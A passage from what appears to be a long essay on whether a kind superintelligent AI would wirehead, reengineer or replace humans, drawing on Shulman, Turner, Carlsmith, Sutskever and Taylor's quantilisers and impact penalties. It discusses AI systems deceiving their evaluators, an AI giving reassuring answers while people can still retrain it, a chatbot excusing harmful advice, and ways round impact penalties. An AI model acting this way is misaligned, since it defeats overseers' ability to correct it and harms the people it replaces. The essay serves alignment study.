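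EA Forum's *Hedonium* adds the broader term *utilitronium*, which can mean matter arranged to produce whatever is ultimately valuable under a given theory. For an AI that counts satisfied preferences, this might be hardware running vast numbers of minds that want fourteen stars to exist, a preference that is already satisfied.

Shulman expected pleasure and pain to take about the same energy to produce, because an engineer would set either one to its maximum instead of using it to guide an animal's behaviour. A commenter objected that a body has many more ways to go wrong than to go right, which might make pain easier to produce. Shulman answered that evolution had tied pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not copy this. Knutsson (2017) focused on these claims about energy and symmetry, and did not dispute that someone could create beings with more pleasure and pain than any human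 can feel.

The comparison between hedonium and human lives matters more to people facing replacement, and nobody has measured how much pleasure a joule can produce in an artificial mind. Shulman's argument relies on the large gap between what biology does with energy and what physics seems to allow. That gap is a good reason to expect that a more efficient arrangement exists, but it is little evidence of how hard one would be to find.

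Shulman was considering what hedonistic utilitarians should expect from the future, and they consider hedonium good. He thought that "even quite weak benevolence" could produce more hedonium than dolorium. So a small welfare term could lead to a future that is excellent by their standard but bad by most others, because humanity would be gone.

Another commenter doubted that anyone would make much hedonium, because civilisations that spent their resources on it would lose out to those that spent them on expanding. Rivals could also extort resources from the civilisations that valued hedonium by threatening to make dolorium. Both points are persuasive if many civilisations are competing, but much less so if a single AI is in control.

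### When nearly all value depends on efficiency

Some theories imply that ordinary human happiness, however widespread, would be a tiny part of the value the future could contain. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with peace, personal freedom and hardly any animal suffering. On some views they consider, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources used, and achieving even half of the best achievable value requires putting almost all available resources to one very specific use. The utopia could then fall short by a factor of billions just because it doesn't fill a galaxy.

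MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value by the gambles it would justify. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and extinction is better than the other for certain. In the earlier example, the simple minds produce 100 times as much happiness as the people. An AI that maximised expected total happiness would therefore give up the people for any chance above 1% of the simple minds, even if failure left no minds at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that someone can rank outcomes this way and still think it wrong to take the gamble, for instance because it imposes a large risk on other people. An AI that cared only about total happiness wouldn't have this reservation.

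The most efficient lives might also be very short. Suppose a life of *t* years is worth √*t*, because each extra year adds less than the one before. One life of 100 years is worth 10, while a hundred one-year lives in succession are worth 100. An AI that maximised the total would then replace its happy minds every year or even more often. If it subtracted a critical level of 2 from the worth of each life, the short lives would total minus 100 and the long one 8, so it would prefer the long life.

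Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which view is right. A future full of what they call happiness machines would lose almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter, but a future of rich human lives would waste enormous resources if only experience matters. This disagreement is a strong reason for people not to commit everything to one theory, but an AI certain of its own standard would see no such reason.

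### Who counts as a person

An AI that wanted people, not just any minds, to be happy would have to decide what a person is. If it defined "person" too broadly, the result could be the nematode paradise described in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soil nematodes outnumber people by tens of billions to one, so they would outweigh humanity even if each counted for only a billionth as much as a person.

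If the AI defines a person narrowly, as anything with a human brain, it can look for whatever meets that definition with the fewest resources. It might start by leaving out the parts of the brain that process images, then keep removing tissue until it reached the smallest piece that still qualified.

In another example from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI decides that it can't spare much matter for humans. It digitises everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first people to master that world become its permanent dictators. Whether this AI has kept humanity or replaced it depends partly on whether a digital copy is the same person as the original. Philosophers dispute this, and the AI would settle it for itself.

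A modern language model would hardly ever mistake a nematode for a person. So these outcomes require an AI that understands the ordinary meaning of "person" but has a goal that uses a different one. This is possible because understanding what people mean by a word doesn't determine an AI's goal. But an AI that learned its goal from human language and examples would at least start with a meaning close to the ordinary one.

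### Keeping the people who already exist

The most direct protection is for the AI to care only about people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Philosophers call such views *person-affecting*. An AI that held one would gain nothing by creating a million simple minds, so it would have no reason to sacrifice anyone for them.

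The protection depends on when someone has to exist to count. If the AI counts whoever exists at the moment, the protection ends as soon as other minds appear, even if the AI didn't create them. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, a simple utilitarian would then give those minds everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. If the AI counts only people alive on a fixed date, as in Hibbard's design, a child born the next day doesn't count. Strict person-affecting views have a similar problem with climate change, because they give people no moral reason to limit the harm to future generations.

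Shulman and Bostrom think a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight but not absolute priority, may appeal to more people. The AI could still find minds efficient enough to overcome the extra weight. In the example, existing people would have to count more than 100 times as much as new minds to avoid being replaced, and every improvement in the new minds would raise that number.

Even under a strict restriction, the AI might not leave people in their bodies. If it regards a digital copy as the same person, it can run the copy 1,000 times faster and give that person 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year. Some people would gladly accept this, but others would regard it as death followed by the creation of someone else.

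Another safeguard is for the AI to care about particular individuals instead of the happiness they contain. Parents who love their child wouldn't exchange the child for a happier one. Christiano described a weak form of this attitude when he argued that people want actual cows to get what cows want. An AI that cared about particular people would treat a person's death as a loss that other happy minds couldn't make up for.

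Habryka doubted that this special concern for existing creatures would survive reflection, and compared it to religious duties. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked to hear that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those future people would have dropped these duties because they no longer found "gods" a useful concept, not because they had become callous. Habryka suspected that "existing", "agent" and "preference" might look just as confused to a mind that understood the world much better. He thought kindness could then develop in thousands or even millions of ways, many of which he wouldn't endorse.

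Christiano still thought that few people besides utilitarians would refuse to spend even a trillionth of their resources on existing creatures. Another participant in the exchange would accept disappearing if, on reflection, the resources had a better use, but expected to want to keep alive anyone who preferred not to die. They thought most humans would agree.

The comparison with gods is weaker than it looks, because people stopped making offerings when they concluded that the gods didn't exist, whereas an AI that reflected on its values would still find humans who objected to being replaced. Habryka's broader point is harder to dismiss. He and Christiano are both thoughtful humans with similar concerns, yet they expect reflection to lead to different places, and an AI's values could easily change more than either of theirs.

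### Caring for all sentient life

Some people would deliberately give an AI a goal that extends beyond humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than building one that cares about human life alone, because the AI itself would be sentient. He argued that people feel some empathy for animals because brains model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves.

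The argument depends on advanced AIs being sentient, which nobody has established. By the same reasoning, an AI would probably empathise most with minds like its own, which would usually be other AIs. Sutskever himself conceded that human empathy for animals might not be big enough, and hens still live in cages even though farmers have that empathy too.

Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them, so this might be a poor goal for anyone who wants humans to keep some control. Eight billion humans would make up 0.0008% of one quadrillion equally weighted minds. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. Later in the interview he described the aim more loosely, as an AI that cares for sentient life, cares for people, is democratic,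 or combines some of these.

An AI's concern for animals could also conflict with what people want long before digital minds outnumbered humans. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The real AI nightmare* (2024) suggests that an AI that took into account every creature that can feel pleasure or pain might close zoos, ban animal testing or destroy some ecosystems to reduce wild animals' suffering. It cites Peter Singer's view that an AI's ultimate goals matter more than whether it is aligned with humans. Many people would welcome some of these changes, so a conflict with human wishes doesn't always mean the AI has gone wrong.

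An AI that cares for all sentient life would replace people with happy minds that need fewer resources if it added up sentient welfare and strictly maximised the total. It could instead care about each existing creature, as a good vet does, without considering whether to exchange a dog for a thousand contented mice. Sutskever similarly warned that people might not like the results if a powerful enough system pursued even a sensible goal, such as caring for sentient life, very single-mindedly. He wanted some limit on the power of the strongest AIs, though he didn't know how to impose one. He also wondered whether developers should avoid building an agent that pursues a reward in the usual way, since people tire of one reward and go after another.

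## Whether a kind AI would maximise welfare at all

Wireheading, engineered people and replacement all depend on an AI that searches hard for whatever scores highest on its measure of welfare. Kind people don't do this. A man who wants his sister to be happy, for example, may phone her every week without working out which use of his time would make her happiest. An AI whose kindness resembled his could know about all three outcomes without choosing any of them.

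### Kindness as an influence on decisions

In the 2023 exchange between Christiano and his critics, Habryka argued that kindness would not survive strong optimisation. Another participant replied that this misdescribes kindness, because a nice person neither tries nor wants to be as nice as possible.

The reply draws on *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions, made up of many habits of thought that operate in particular situations. Someone who values candy might reach for a piece when they see it, or plan a trip to the shop when hungry. Turner thinks it makes no sense to talk of maximising this value, because no part of the person's brain scores every possible future by how much candy it contains. Losing one of the habits also wouldn't make the person start pursuing a distorted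 version of candy.

He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. The boy could grow to value working hard, or he could grow to want only to do whatever his mother would rate highly. At first he behaves much the same either way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve the gym, and the boy who wants high ratings starts spending time there. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees would earn a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A boy who valued hard work would have no reason to look for such a trick, even if he were just as clever.

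The boy who wants high ratings suffers from an extreme form of the *optimiser's curse* (also called regressional Goodhart), in which the highest estimate tends to be too high. If all the options are equally good and the errors in the estimates follow a standard normal distribution, the highest of three estimates is about 0.85 too high on average, and the highest of a million is about 4.9 too high. Turner accepts that he makes such mistakes when choosing among three research projects, but he doesn't expect them to kill him. An AI that scored every possible plan would do much worse, because some plans would deceive whoever was scoring them. Turner thinks a simpler goal, such as petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe, wouldn't prevent this.

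Developers do train language models using a scorer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that a system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal. Turner's argument is about the finished AI's goals, which may differ from the signal that trained it, just as a child who gets gold stars for reading can grow up to love books.

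But an AI that values human pleasure for its own sake wouldn't be fooling itself by stimulating people's brains. A commenter on Turner's work points out that his approach replaces the danger that the AI tries to trick its evaluator with the danger that its values differ from what people wanted. Turner agrees that values matter, and he expects a superintelligence that cared about paperclips but not people to kill everyone.

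Turner's sketch of how such an AI might plan also involves a lot of searching. The AI starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five possible changes, and adopts the first that improves the plan. It repeats this until it can't think of an improvement. An AI that wanted people to have more pleasure might start with better food and arrive at brain stimulation many improvements later. He says the sketch leaves a lot out, and an AI with several values would have reasons to stop earlier. The man who phones his sister also likes talking to her, and he couldn't do that if she were in a permanent state of bliss.

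A commenter on *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against* doubts that such a mixture of values would last. In the commenter's view, separate values are a middle stage, after which a reflective mind merges them into one goal and pursues only that. The AI might decide that its concern for keeping humans around serves a more abstract purpose that doesn't require humans. Most people who reflect on their values don't end up with a single goal, but people can't rewrite their own minds, so they may be a poor guide to an AI that can.

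### Horrifying results that an AI could foresee

Another participant in the 2023 exchange argued that agents won't go through a process if they can predict that the result will horrify them, so an AI that had anything like kindness when it began to improve itself would try to make sure it ended up recognisably kind. The participant saw no good argument for being very confident that an AI would have no kindness at all when it began to improve itself.

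Turner illustrates this kind of foresight by imagining a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, he can stay away and try to change. An AI that knew itself equally well might refuse to look for the most efficient way of producing happiness if it expected the search to end with replacing people.

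This works only if the result horrifies the AI as well as the people. One of Turner's critics objected that the AI itself decides which ideas are traps, and it might see a clever solution where its programmer would see an exploit. An AI with Bentham's standard would foresee a world of stimulated brains and want it. Foresight is more useful to an AI that still cares about what people want and is considering whether to replace that concern with a simpler theory.

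The AI also has to look far enough ahead. It might change itself in many small steps, like the woman who approved of each change but would have rejected the final result. To avoid this, it would have to keep judging the likely end result by its original values.

One commenter argues that if many AIs compete for resources, those that set a little aside for humans will lose ground to those that don't, unless the AIs learn to coordinate or one gets far ahead. But if kindness slows an AI's growth by only one part in a trillion per generation, the AI would take about a trillion generations to fall behind its rivals by a factor of 2.7. The danger is more serious early on, when Earth is a large share of the AIs' resources. A patient AI could behave as ruthlessly as its rivals until it was secure and then act on its kindness, but the people it cared about might be dead by then.

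### Responding to what people want

Christiano thought that people who want to help a creature normally pay attention to whether it likes the help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in an essay about being nicer than "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He thinks niceness involves responding directly to other agents' preferences. In his view, if aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, even if someone else could put their atoms to better use.

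Carlsmith argues that utilitarianism has the same problem as Clippy, the hypothetical AI that maximises paperclips, because in theory it would turn human bodies into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Replacing hedonium with something more appealing wouldn't solve the problem, because whatever arrangement of matter an agent likes best is unlikely to include the people who now exist. So someone who woke up as a powerful stranger among weak aliens and let them live would have to care about more than which arrangement of matter is best.

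He then imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend most of their money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. Someone who wanted to maximise happiness in the world would regret the waste, but a liberal would leave them alone. Carlsmith uses the term *meddling preferences* for wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs. An AI that respected such boundaries wouldn't wirehead an unwilling person, even if it believed that pleasure was the only good.

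An AI that respected people's lives and property could still fill distant galaxies with hedonium, since that respect would do little to limit what it does with its own resources. It could also create new people who are easy to satisfy, because people who don't yet exist can't refuse. So boundaries protect existing people much better than they protect humanity's future.

Boundaries also have exceptions. Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may step in to stop parents from abusing their children, even inside the family home, but he notes that such interventions usually prevent one person from violating another's boundaries. An AI that ignored this qualification and treated ordinary grief or boredom as a serious enough harm could find a reason to interfere with everyone.

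An AI that cared only about preferences would have a different problem. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, the view that all that matters is satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because of what it implies about sadists and possible people. For example, an AI that counted the preferences of people it could create might create vast numbers of people who wanted very little.

A participant in the 2023 exchange suggested that, as a first approximation, being kind to a weaker civilisation would mean giving it some resources and letting it run its own affairs, then working out which kinds of contact wouldn't corrupt it. The participant thought that talk of preferences and optimisation encourages interference, because it makes every unsatisfied preference look like a waste. An AI that followed this suggestion wouldn't wirehead, alter or kill people, but it also wouldn't cure their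 diseases or stop their wars. The participant acknowledged that a civilisation can also ruin itself without outside help, as the danger from AI shows.

Carlsmith asks what human niceness consists of and leaves open whether AIs will have it. He also doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would arrive at the same ethics. So his essay gives good reason to think that an AI could care about people without maximising their welfare, but little indication of how likely training is to produce such an AI.

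### Whether kindness survives reflection

Soares thinks an AI could care about weak agents' preferences in many different ways, only a small fraction of which would be acceptable. Habryka adds that an AI that started out caring in an acceptable way might not continue to do so.

Habryka compares kindness to people's wish for a continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. This wish is clear enough today. If people could copy themselves, edit their memories and run slightly different versions of their minds, it would no longer be clear how to act on the wish, and they might resolve the confusion in very different ways. He expects the idea of respecting existing creatures' preferences to become unclear in a similar way.

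One commenter suggests that an AI could break its concept of a human into simpler parts and reassemble them to fit its other goals better, much as people might remove an animal's aggression towards them. If the AI decided that what matters about people is their momentary states of mind, it might fill the universe with copies of blissful states, each frozen in a single moment.

The same commenter argues that modern ideas of how to care for others took thousands of years to develop. A medieval person given superintelligent power might make their own family miserable while trying to help. The ideas improved because people who received bad care objected, and some had enough power to make their carers listen. An AI in control of the world would face no such pressure. This is a good reason to doubt that its kindness would improve over time, but a language model at least starts with the modern ideas,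 because its training data includes those objections.

One reply to Habryka is that some options would be good under most of the meanings the concept might split into. For example, two people could disagree about whether helping fish means giving them pleasure or letting them live naturally, and still agree that cleaning up a polluted river would help them. A free life with plenty of resources does fairly well on pleasure, satisfied desires and autonomy. But an AI that settled on one meaning and maximised it would have no reason to choose something that did fairly well on the others.

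Another participant asked why someone who cares about an alien's preferences couldn't also care about how the alien would want to reflect on those preferences. An AI with this attitude would treat people according to what they would mean by kindness, instead of using its own understanding of it. It would still have to decide whose understanding to use when its actions could change what people think, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

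Soares's claim that acceptable versions are a small part of the range also doesn't show that they are unlikely, because training doesn't pick a version at random. Nobody knows how much training on human examples improves the odds, or how much of that improvement would survive the kind of reflection Habryka describes. Soares's argument is a strong reason not to be confident in a kind outcome, but it gives no reason to expect wireheading rather than something stranger.

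### Machine-made faces

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that small errors in what an AI learns about human values might do little damage. She compared values to faces. Programs trained on photographs generate faces that look right, without leaving out essential features such as the nose, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look human.

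Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that these programs produce typical faces and don't search for the image with the highest possible face score. Such a search might find an image that doesn't look like a face at all. Similarly, an AI could learn to act as kind people do, but still cause a disaster if it searched for the plan that scored highest on a learned measure of kindness. The measure would have to be reliable for plans unlike any in its training, which is much harder to achieve.

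A commenter pointed out that planning might work more like generating faces. Some image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, guided by a second program that judges how well the picture fits a description. An AI could generate plans in this way, using one model of what typically happens and another that favours better outcomes. In a simple version, the probability of a plan is proportional to

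(how typical the plan is) × exp(β × score),

where β sets how strongly the AI favours high scores. Suppose ordinary kind plans make up all but a millionth of typical plans, wireheading makes up the rest, and wireheading scores 10 points higher.

| β | Chance of wireheading |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

A good model of ordinary kindness protects people while the AI only weakly favours high scores, but the protection fails quickly as that preference strengthens. Grace's comparison is therefore encouraging about what machines can learn, but it doesn't show that the learned concept is safe to maximise.

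Today's language models are an obvious place to look for such a concept, since they learn from human writing and developers train them to be considerate. One could ask a model whether it would wirehead people, give them contentment implants or replace them with happier minds. A refusal would be evidence that the model understood what people object to and that its training rewarded saying so, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent successor would do. An AI that planned to impose its own standard would have good reason to give the same answer while people could still retrain it. If, for example, 95% of kind AIs and 90% of the others would refuse, a refusal should raise an observer's estimate that an AI is kind from 50% to only about 51%.

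A model's choices would be more informative than its words, particularly if they had consequences. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained almost always explained its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a model can express concern for people while harming them. Researchers could give a model control over simulated people and the ability to impose something that would raise their reported satisfaction but that they had refused. If the model respected such refusals in many varied tests, that would be some evidence against the argument. But it would have only the options of a weak system, and nobody knows which of its values would prevail if a more powerful version had time to reflect and rewrite itself.

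### Accepting less than the maximum

Even if an AI scores plans by the welfare they would produce, its developers could limit how hard it searches for better ones. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough. If people's present lives are good enough by the AI's standard, a satisficing AI can leave them alone.

But wireheading would also be good enough, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer ordinary lives. Suppose 1,000 plans meet the threshold and 10 of them leave people as they are. An AI that picks one at random has a 1% chance of leaving people as they are. Turner similarly warns that a random plan that meets a high threshold might often involve building a malign superintelligence. If the AI instead picks the passing plan that uses the fewest resources, it may choose brain stimulation, as in the earlier model with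 a cap on welfare. It would be safer for the AI to check first whether the present meets the threshold, and to change nothing if it does. This protects people only while their lives meet the threshold, and ordinary lives might score very poorly by the AI's standard.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the *quantiliser*, a compromise between imitation and maximising. Its designers first choose a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every plan, such as the probability that a decent human guardian would choose it. The AI ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks a plan at random from that fraction according to the base probabilities. If *q* is 1, the AI imitates the guardian, and as *q* shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

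No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any harm that can't be negative, this means that

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution)/*q*.

The limit applies to every kind of harm, including those that the AI's standard doesn't measure. Suppose that one guardian in a million would wirehead the people in their care, and that this plan scores highest. A maximiser would always choose it, but a quantiliser with *q* = 1% would choose it once in 10,000 times.

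The limit protects less against harms that more guardians would choose. If one guardian in a thousand would keep people on pleasant drugs, and only wireheading scores higher, the quantiliser would choose drugs about 10% of the time. The chance of choosing wireheading at least once also grows with repeated decisions, reaching about 63% over 10,000 independent ones.

The designers still have to find a suitable base distribution and value of *q*, and Turner doubts that suitable ones exist if the base makes every possible plan equally likely. Human behaviour is a more promising base, but no human guardian has been able to rewrite brains or create minds, so nobody knows how a typical one would use that power.

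Designers could also penalise the AI for changing the world. In one version, which Turner helped to develop, the AI has a set of extra goals, and the penalty depends on how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve them compared with doing nothing. Suppose rewiring everyone would add 1,000 units of welfare but carry a penalty of 5. If the AI gives welfare a weight of 0.001, the extra welfare counts for 1, so the AI leaves people alone. If the weight is 0.01, the extra welfare counts for 10, and the AI rewires them. With this penalty, caring less about welfare makes the AI safer, whereas in the budget model the weight did not affect which method ranked highest.

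If the penalty grows with the square of each change, and each step starts a new comparison, the AI can reduce the total penalty to a thousandth by splitting a change into 1,000 equal steps. Comparing everything with what would have happened if the AI had never acted closes this loophole, but then curing a disease also counts as a large impact.

Developers would have to build all three limits into the AI. Even if they failed to give it the goals they intended, they might have succeeded in limiting its search, since *q* may be easier to specify than human welfare. But an effective impact penalty should have stopped the AI from taking over.

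The protections compare as follows:

| Protection | Wireheading | Engineered people | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values that guide choices | Helps if the AI values more than pleasure | Helps if the AI values people's present aims | Helps if the AI values particular people |
| Foresight of horrifying results | Helps if wireheading would horrify the AI too | May miss gradual changes | Helps if the AI cares about more than total happiness |
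| Responding to what people want | Protects anyone who refuses | Protects existing people, but less well against small steps | Protects existing people, but not a human future |
| Imitating typical kindness | Works until the AI favours high scores too strongly | Works within the same limit | Works within the same limit |
| Satisficing | Permits it if it passes the threshold | Permits it, especially if it saves resources | Permits it, especially if it saves resources |
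| Quantiliser | At most 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution | Same limit, though milder changes may be common in the base | Same limit, if the base rarely includes it |
| Impact penalty | Discourages it if the welfare weight is small | Discourages sudden changes more reliably than gradual ones | Discourages it if the penalty registers the loss of people |
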